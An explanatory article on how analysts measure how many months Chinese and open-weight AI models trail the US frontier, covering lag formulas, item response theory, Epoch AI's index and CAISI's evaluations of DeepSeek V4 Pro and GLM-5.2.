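# What "a few months behind" means when US and Chinese AI models are compared

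## How a difference in test scores becomes a number of months

Researchers, officials and journalists often describe the gap between US and Chinese AI as a length of time. "Seven months behind" means that the best Chinese model today scores about as well on some set of tests as the best US model did seven months ago. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from near parity to eight months or more, partly because of differences in how the gap is calculated. The size of the gap matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow much larger.

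The models being compared are large language models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The leading US developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download them and run the model themselves. The leading US models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API).

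A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of bugs to fix in real software. The frontier of a group of models is the best score that any model in the group has reached by a given date. It stays level until a new model beats the record, then jumps to the new score. Researchers estimate the lag by comparing the US and Chinese frontiers over time.

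### Lag and score gap

The simplest comparison is the score gap, the difference between the best US and Chinese models' scores on the same day. When Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A reader who does not know the scale cannot tell whether three points represent two weeks of progress or a year.

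The lag turns the comparison on its side. Write F(t) for the following group's best score on day t, and L(s) for the leading group's best score on day s. Find the last day s on which L(s) was no higher than F(t), allowing a small tolerance ε for measurement error. The lag on day t is the time since then:

lag(t) = t − max { s ≤ t : L(s) ≤ F(t) + ε }

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, uses this procedure to estimate that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months. It applies a tolerance of one point on its own index.

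The definition allows more than one defensible count, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leading group releases a model that scores 100 on 1 January, one that scores 110 on 1 May and one that scores 120 on 1 September. The following group releases a model that scores 108 on 1 August. The leader passed 108 on 1 May, so by the formula, with no tolerance, the lag on 1 August is three months. Another analyst could object that the follower has not beaten the May model, only the January one, so the lag is seven months. The leading developers presumably had a system that could score 108 sometime between January and May, but outsiders see only the releases.

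The same thing happens with real models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released on 26 December 2024, scored about 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI's table of scores, the US frontier passed that level on 12 September, when OpenAI released its first o1 models, a lag of three and a half months. The lag is just over six months if it is counted from 20 June, when the last US record-holder that DeepSeek-V3 had beaten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was released. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on Artificial Analysis scores instead of the ECI, pairs DeepSeek-V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus and gives a lag of 9.8 months.

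The tolerance matters as much as the starting point. With a tolerance of two points in the invented example, the follower's 108 counts as equal to the May model's 110. The May model is still the leader's best on 1 August, so the lag on that day drops from three months to zero. Epoch AI tested the effect on real data when it estimated the open-weight lag for January to May 2026. It refitted its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an older closed model as matched if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months under that rule, and six months when the open-weight model's central estimate had to be strictly higher.

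### How the lag grows between releases

The next table continues the invented example for three more months, during which the follower releases nothing.

| Date | Leader's best | Follower's best | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 110 | 108 | 2 points | 3 months |
| 1 September | 120 | 108 | 12 points | 4 months |
| 1 October | 120 | 108 | 12 points | 5 months |
| 1 November | 120 | 108 | 12 points | 6 months |

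The score gap jumps on the day the leader releases its model and then stays the same, while the lag grows by one day every day until the follower sets its next record. The September model doesn't affect the lag, which would still be six months on 1 November even if that model had scored 200.

A lag measured on release day is shorter than the average lag over all days. If a follower sets a new record every four months, and each new model is three months behind on release day, the lag grows from three months to seven before the next release brings it back to three. The average is five months. On a regular schedule like this, the average lag equals the release-day lag plus half the interval between releases.

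*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for the same model, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi was unchanged and still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi's 337, but this difference did not affect the lag, which is counted from the day Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score.

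Two estimates for the same period can therefore differ because they average different things. The chart that pairs DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus plots release-day lags, which are about 2 to 3.5 months for recent open-weight leaders. Epoch AI's four-month figure is a daily average. The estimates also use different indexes, so averaging explains only part of the difference.

### One scale for models that took different tests

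All of this assumes that every model has a score on the same scale. In practice testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and the benchmarks of 2023 are too easy for the models of 2026. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, offers a way round the problem. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from one table of results. In its simplest form the probability of a correct answer is

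p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. A model of ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 2.

Suppose there are two tests, A and B. The questions within each test are equally hard, and we set the difficulty of A at 0. Model X scores 88 per cent on A and 50 per cent on B, which puts both its ability and the difficulty of B at 2. Model Y takes only test A and scores 73 per cent, so its ability is 1. Model Z takes only test B and also scores 73 per cent, so its ability is 3. Y and Z took different tests and got the same percentage, but we can tell that Z's ability is two units higher because X took both tests.

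*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI models, and its method underlies the ECI. US government evaluators also use IRT to estimate the Chinese lag. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and estimated the rest of the structure from the overlaps. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, which do little to connect the tests. Each benchmark also gets a slope, α, so that the predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a gentle slope, so scores on it rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

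Textbook IRT uses whether a model answered each question right or wrong, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score over a whole benchmark because results for single questions are often unavailable. This makes the benchmarks' weights somewhat arbitrary. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count double, even though no model's answers had changed.

A bigger simplification is using one number to represent everything a model can do. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, than their overall capability predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. So when an index matches a Chinese model with a US model from seven months earlier, the two are level on a weighted average, but the Chinese model may be ahead in mathematics and well behind in something else.

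The open-weight lag varies a good deal from test to test. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, calculated it separately for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis tracks. The lag had fallen from 15 months to a month or two on the coding index but had grown moderately on most of the others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

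### Saturation and the pace of progress

A benchmark becomes saturated when strong models all score so near the top that their scores no longer separate them. Percentages in this range understate gaps in ability. Under the IRT formula, on a test of equally hard questions, a rise from 95 to 98 per cent takes about as much added ability as a rise from 50 to 72. Random error also has a larger effect on the estimated lag near the ceiling. If the leading group's successive models scored 95, 96 and 97 over a year, one point of luck in the follower's score would change the estimate by months.

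Saturation is common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured the score gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 text benchmarks and compared it with the gap's statistical error. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, which by their formula means that the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends on how they calculated the error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes the error larger. When they used the real number of questions instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but more than four in five moved to a different one of the paper's five saturation categories. Their finding that older and smaller tests tend to be more saturated is more reliable, since those two factors stood out consistently in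 their regressions.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle behind this, in which someone builds a benchmark that separates current models, developers work on it until all their models do well, and everyone moves to a harder one. Any measurement of the lag over several years has to account for these changes of test, either by joining the benchmarks statistically, as the ECI does, or by treating each period separately, as Cloutier and colleagues prefer.

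Even on a scale without a ceiling, the number of months a score gap represents depends on how fast the leading group was improving over that range of scores. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for earlier models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A 7-point gap represents 14 months of progress at the earlier rate and 6 months at the later one. If the frontier speeds up enough, a follower can fall further behind in points while its lag in months gets shorter.

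Dividing a gap by a pace is also a way to check a published lag. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap between closed and open-weight models at 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points comes to nearly seven months. That is close to the six months Epoch AI found under its strict matching rule, and far from the four months it reported under its lenient one. The lenient rule counts an open-weight model as matching any closed model it might plausibly equal, and at this pace a few points of leeway shorten the lag by two or three months.

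### Open-weight lag as a stand-in for Chinese lag

Many of the figures above compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with US ones. The two gaps tend to be similar. Epoch AI noted that its US–China gap closely resembled the gap between closed and open-weight models, and called this unsurprising because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier US models are closed. News coverage often treats the two comparisons as one. For example, the Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* uses a single number for models it labels both Chinese and open-weight.

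The open-weight lag can stand in for China's lag only while the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best Chinese model is open-weight. The first condition did not hold in July 2024, when the leading open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, from the US company Meta. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed frontier on release. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table that month, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored more than three points below Llama, so the open-weight lag made China look closer to the frontier than it was. By December 2026 the position had reversed. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi was 93 days behind.

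The second condition fails whenever a Chinese developer holds back its best weights. Alibaba, for example, offered its large Qwen3-Max model only through an API. The condition can also fail temporarily. Willison reported that customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 and that Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. On Raschka's index, Kimi was 52 days behind as a Chinese model when customers could first use it, and 64 days behind as an open-weight model when its weights were released.

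Epoch AI's seven-month figure for Chinese models is an average since 2023 with a one-point tolerance, while its four-month figure for open-weight models covers five months of 2026 under the more lenient resampling rule. Because the two figures use different periods and rules, the difference between them is not evidence that the best Chinese models trail other open-weight ones.

### Looking backward and looking forward

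Every lag defined so far measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Readers often want to know when the follower will reach the leader's current level, which these lags don't determine.

In the invented example, the follower stood at 108 on 1 August and the leader reached 120 on 1 September. The leader had been gaining 10 points every four months. If the follower improves steadily at that pace, it reaches 120 in late December, nearly four months after the leader. If it improves at half that pace, it reaches 120 in mid-May, more than eight months after the leader. The backward-looking lag on 1 August was three months in both cases.

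A forward-looking lag can be measured only once the follower has caught up. Cloutier and colleagues measured several such lags for open-weight models, counting from the first closed model of each era. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to pass o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they regard as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the lag halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence for a trend, and the latest lag depends on which model they count from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it, which is well over half of 8.5. Lags measured this way also tend to be too short for recent models, because they leave out closed models that no open-weight model has yet matched.

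The other way to get a forward-looking answer is to extend a trend. The open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In a piece written about six months before the date in its title, Dborin drew a straight line through that lag and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across the 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, the lag on Raschka's related index was 93 days.

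## Epoch AI's estimate of seven months

Epoch AI compared US and Chinese models on the ECI from 2023 to December 2025 and found that the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from a US developer, if Google DeepMind counts as one. Epoch AI's table lists it under both the US and the UK.

The scores behind the estimate are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation for a single day. For 31 December 2025, the result ranges from 4.8 to 8.5 months, depending on how close two scores must be to count as equal and which edition of the scores one uses.

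### How the index gets its scale

The ECI predicts scores with the formula from Ho and colleagues, σ(α(C − D)). Epoch fits the index by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring these predictions closest to the recorded scores.

The recorded scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D, and so every prediction, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Fixing the capabilities of two models sets both the starting point and the size of a point. In all three sets of capability scores that Epoch AI published with its lag estimates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 is at exactly 150.

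One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the difference in score between those two models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so one point corresponded to about three weeks of progress over that period.

Testers often run the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI scored these levels separately in October 2025, and GPT-5 got 150.00 at medium effort but 148.45 at high effort. This difference is larger than the one-point tolerance in the US–China estimate. Extra reasoning is unlikely to have made GPT-5 less capable, so the difference probably comes from noise and from testers running different benchmarks at each level. The later sets of scores give each model a single figure for all its settings.

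Models with too few benchmark results get no score. Two examples are the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. The measured lag is shorter if a missing model would have set a US record, and longer if it would have set a Chinese one.

### From scores to seven months

For each country, Epoch AI lists the models that had the country's highest ECI on the day they came out. It drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B for the US and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B for China, because the data start in January 2023 and these two probably weren't at the true frontier. It then calculates the lag, with the one-point tolerance, for each day on which both countries have a model left. The average of these daily lags is seven months.

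The 14-month maximum comes from the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it scores 125.76. The best Chinese model of that year, Yi-34B from the start-up 01.AI, scores 117.26. DeepSeek-V2 followed on 7 May 2024, 13.8 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI describes it as the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4, but it scores 125.54, so it counts as catching up only because of the tolerance. The first Chinese model in the table to score higher than GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

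An average since 2023 counts each day of this early period as much as each recent day. Applying the written procedure to 2025 alone gives an average lag of about four months.

That figure is rough, because following Epoch AI's written procedure does not reproduce its reported range. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 scores 139.33. The US frontier had passed that level on 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. This makes the lag about one month, yet the reported minimum is four. The lag is 4.3 months if it is counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the last US record-holder that R1 had beaten. But counting that way also gives lags of up to 18 months in 2024, well over the reported maximum. Epoch AI probably made some choice that its description doesn't mention.

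### The lag on 31 December 2025

The lag at the end of 2025 is easier to check because Epoch AI notes that no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by then. The lags below are calculated from two editions of Epoch AI's scores, one that runs to December 2025 and one from May 2026. Epoch AI has not published these lags itself.

| Model | Released | December 2025 scores | May 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
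| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 | 145.07 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 | 147.27 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.75 | 148.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | 24 September 2025 | 145.28 | 144.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 1 December 2025 | 144.60 | 146.46 |

The four US models in the table each set a new US record. In the December scores, the best Chinese model is Qwen3-Max, at 145.28. With a one-point tolerance, it counts as equal to any US model scoring up to 146.28, which includes Gemini 2.5 Pro but not o3. The lag therefore runs from o3's release on 16 April to 31 December, 259 days, or 8.5 months.

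With a two-point tolerance, the limit rises to 147.28 and Qwen3-Max counts as equal to o3. The next US record-holder is o3-pro, and the lag drops to 6.7 months. Some analysts might leave out o3-pro because it is an enhanced version of o3. The first US model above the limit would then be Grok 4, with a score of 147.42. xAI released it on 9 July, so the lag would drop to 5.7 months.

Widening the tolerance from zero to one point doesn't change the lag here, but widening it from one to two shortens it by nearly two months. The US frontier moves in jumps, so a wider tolerance has no effect until it reaches the next record, at which point the lag shrinks by the full time between two releases.

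### Refitting the scores

Each time Epoch AI refits the index, the scores of old models change too. If new results show that a benchmark was harder than it had seemed, each model's result on it counts for more. By May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen from fifth to first among the Chinese models of 2025, and Qwen3-Max had dropped from first to fifth.

Repeating the calculation for 31 December 2025 with the May scores gives a shorter lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 now sets the Chinese frontier at 146.46, so a one-point tolerance extends to 147.46, just enough to include o3 at its new score of 147.27. The lag is then measured from o3-pro and is 6.7 months. A two-point tolerance also includes o3-pro, so the lag is measured from GPT-5 and is 4.8 months.

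| Tolerance | Lag with December 2025 scores | Lag with May 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 point | 8.5 months | 6.7 months |
| 2 points | 6.7 months | 4.8 months |

All six figures describe the same models on the same day.

Refitting also affects the 14-month maximum. In the May scores, DeepSeek-V2 has 124.41 and GPT-4 has 125.96, a gap that exceeds a one-point tolerance. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 is therefore Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, which lengthens the lag to nearly 15 months.

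How versions of a model are grouped can matter even more. The December 2025 edition has one score, 136.51, for both the original DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024 and the update of March 2025. By the one-point rule, that score puts the original nine days behind the US frontier on its release day. The May 2026 edition separates the two versions and puts the original at 133.13, which gives the release-day lag of three and a half months mentioned earlier.

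Some of the largest changes came between October and December 2025, when the separate scores for different settings disappeared. Over that period, the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose from 134.84 to 140.37. That difference equals several months of progress at any recent pace, so comparing a Chinese score from one edition with a US score from another can misstate the gap by months.

### How uncertain the scores are

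The scores have confidence intervals, some of them very wide. In the December 2025 edition, Qwen3-Max's interval runs from 139.81 to 153.20. That range extends from below the score of o1, which held the US record at the start of 2025, to above the score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December. It covers most of what the US frontier gained in a year.

Other models have narrower intervals that still overlap. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scores 0.02 points less than Qwen3-Max, and its interval runs from 141.93 to 148.42, while o3's runs from 144.48 to 148.80. The figure of 8.5 months requires that the best Chinese model of 2025 was really below o3, and these intervals don't show whether it was.

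Comparing two models' separate intervals exaggerates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, though, because the errors are partly shared. In the May 2026 scores, the intervals for most recent models extend about three points below the score and six to eight points above it. The interval for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, extends 3.2 points below and 7.7 above, and the interval for GPT-5.5, released the same month, extends 2.8 below and 7.6 above. The intervals are probably similar because the top of the scale stretches or shrinks as a whole when the benchmark results vary. This would move both models' scores in the same direction and change the difference between them much less.

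### Open-weight models: from three months to four

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of three months since January 2023, with a score gap of around 7 points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it put the lag between open-weight and closed models at four months and the gap at 8 points, which it called slightly larger than the earlier gap. The first estimate is an average over almost three years and the second covers only five months, so the one-month difference doesn't show that the lag has grown steadily.

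The May estimate accounts for shared error. It uses the resampling method described earlier, which is called a paired bootstrap because both models' scores in each comparison come from the same refit of the index.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the pairing matters. Suppose that two models' scores each have a standard error of 3 points, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is

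√(3² + 3² − 2 × 0.8 × 3 × 3) ≈ 1.9 points.

If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2 points. With normally distributed errors, Epoch AI's 5 per cent rule counts an open-weight model as matching a closed one even if it scores up to 1.64 standard errors lower. That is about 3 points for the paired comparison, and about 7 points if one wrongly treats the errors as independent.

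Under this rule, a closed model has to be significantly better to count as ahead, so uncertainty always shortens the estimated lag. If Epoch AI had fewer benchmark results and noisier scores, more of the older closed models would count as matched, and open-weight models would seem closer to the frontier.

The average lag rises from four months to six under the stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate. On 28 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model with a score was Kimi K2.6, at 151.60. The US frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45, so the lag on 28 May was 6.3 months under the stricter rule.

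If Kimi beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5 per cent of the refits, the lag is measured from the next record, which OpenAI set on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro. That model scores 154.19, and the lag becomes 5.5 months. If Kimi also beats GPT-5.2 Pro in 5 per cent of the refits, the starting date moves to 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. Kimi's score is still 151.60, but allowing for a difference of less than three points has shortened the lag by more than two and a half months, to 3.7 months.

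Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The leading developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable models. Both reasons also apply to the US–China estimate, because it compares largely the same models.

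Epoch AI says the gap for open-weight models closely resembles the gap for Chinese models, yet the averages are three months and seven months over almost the same years. This difference probably has more to do with the matching rule than with the nationality of the models. US and French companies made many of the best open-weight models in 2023 and early 2024, but those models also fell well short of GPT-4. No open-weight model released before April 2024 came within seven points of GPT-4 in the December 2025 scores, so by the one-point rule, open-weight models would also have had a long lag in that period.

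### Lags between US companies

Other US companies also took a long time to catch up with GPT-4. In the December 2025 scores, Anthropic first passed it with Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, eleven and a half months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about ten weeks later. The longest lag in the US–China estimate mostly reflects OpenAI's lead over everyone else.

The one-point rule can measure how far any developer is behind the US frontier. The next table, also calculated from Epoch AI's data, uses the December 2025 scores for 31 December 2025 and the May 2026 scores for 28 May 2026.

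| Developer | Best model, 31 December 2025 | Lag | Best model, 28 May 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4 months | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 6.7 months | Grok 4.20 | 3.7 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 15.6 months | Muse Spark | 3.2 months |
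| All Chinese developers | Qwen3-Max | 8.5 months | Kimi K2.6 | 6.3 months |

At the end of 2025, xAI was less than two months ahead of the best Chinese model, and Meta was seven months behind that model. A lag of six or seven months was therefore no greater than the gap between the leading US company and some of its US rivals. xAI did not lack resources. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, training Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute as training Qwen3-Max (5 × 10²⁶ operations compared with 1.5 × 10²⁵).

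By late May 2026 all five US companies were ahead of the best Chinese model. Meta's lag had fallen the most, from more than 15 months to just over three, after it released Muse Spark, a closed model, on 8 April. China's lag fell from 8.5 months to 6.3, but part of that drop comes from the refitting. With the May scores for both dates, the Chinese lag goes from 6.7 months to 6.3.

The Chinese row gives the best result from many developers, so it does not show the differences between them. On 28 May, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all had a lag of 6.3 months, even though their best scores ranged from 149.94 to 151.60. With the one-point tolerance, all three had caught up with GPT-5 Pro, at 150.21, but none had reached the next US record-holder, Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.45. DeepSeek's lag of 11.6 months is misleading because its best model with a score was still DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been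 out for five weeks but did not yet have a score.

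## The US government's estimate of eight months, and the effect of secret test questions

The US government's estimate of how far Chinese models trail comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI runs its tests itself and keeps some of the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

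The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, 2026). The evaluations in this section were published under the name CAISI. The centre's duties include testing commercial models for security risks and assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

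### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the percentage scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and three US models. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model, has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems.

| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
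| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Secret | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Mostly secret | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
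| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

The cyber test consists of 285 hacking puzzles. CAISI gave DeepSeek only some of them and estimated the rest of its score statistically. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the three mathematics tests come from competitions for advanced high-school students. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which does not publish the questions in this set, although a few outside parties may have seen them.

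PortBench is CAISI's own test. The model receives a working command-line tool, a program that people operate by typing commands, and has to rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version and records the percentage it passes. A model that can see the test cases can write code that passes them without reproducing the rest of the program. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark of the same kind, is also designed to prevent this.

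CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory to combine the results, fitting it to individual task results instead of benchmark averages. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, seven more than the table shows. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain, so a domain with more benchmarks doesn't count for more.

The resulting scores are on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. GPT-5.5 has 1260, Opus 4.6 has 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek therefore correspond to an odds ratio of

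10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 per cent of the time. On a task that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61 per cent of the time.

The percentages in the table can make the difference look smaller because they average over easy and hard tasks. On the cyber test, scores of 71 and 32 per cent differ in odds by a factor of only about 5. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that DeepSeek solves 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, an average of 50 per cent. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99, 93 and 61 per cent of them, an average of about 85 per cent. The odds for those two averages differ by a factor of about 5.5, compared with 14 on each task.

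### Where DeepSeek loses ground

Averaging the nine percentages with CAISI's weights gives a rough idea of where the gap comes from. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points in cyber security, 33 in abstract reasoning, 20.5 in software engineering, 5.5 in natural sciences and 2 in mathematics. The average gap across the five domains is 20 points. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which together have half the weight. If all nine benchmarks had equal weight, the average gap would fall to 14 points, because mathematics would count for a third instead of a fifth.

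The domains also have unequal influence on the fitted scores, even though their weights are equal. In this form of IRT, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, and about 0.04 for one it solves 96 per cent of the time. All four models score at least 90 per cent on the mathematics tests, so those tests do little to distinguish them.

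### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report gives a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performs about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old when CAISI made the comparison. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results.

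In CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with GPT-5 overall, but it scored higher on four of the public benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent to GPT-5's 63 on SWE-bench Verified, 90 to 87 on GPQA, 97 to 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 to 92 on SMT. The GPT-5 scores come from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model from Moonshot. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, so the differences are approximate. But if V4 Pro is ahead on these four tests and level overall, it is presumably behind GPT-5 on some of the others.

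The eight-month figure also depends on where the count starts. CAISI counts from 7 August 2025, the release date of GPT-5, which is the model V4 Pro matched. Epoch AI's method would count from the release of the first US model that V4 Pro did not match. On the ECI, the first US model well above GPT-5 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. By that rule, a Chinese model that equalled GPT-5 in late April 2026 would be about five months behind.

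CAISI also fitted straight lines to the scores of successive record-setting models from the US and China, and concluded that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. Fitting a line smooths out the jumps between releases, so the comparison depends less on the starting date, but it assumes that both countries have improved at a steady pace.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. If GPT-5 is near 800 on CAISI's scale, the US frontier rose by about 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 55 points a month. The 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting these particular tests, and a different set of tests could change the estimate by months.

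### GLM-5.2 and the change from eight months to six

CAISI's next general evaluation showed a shorter lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

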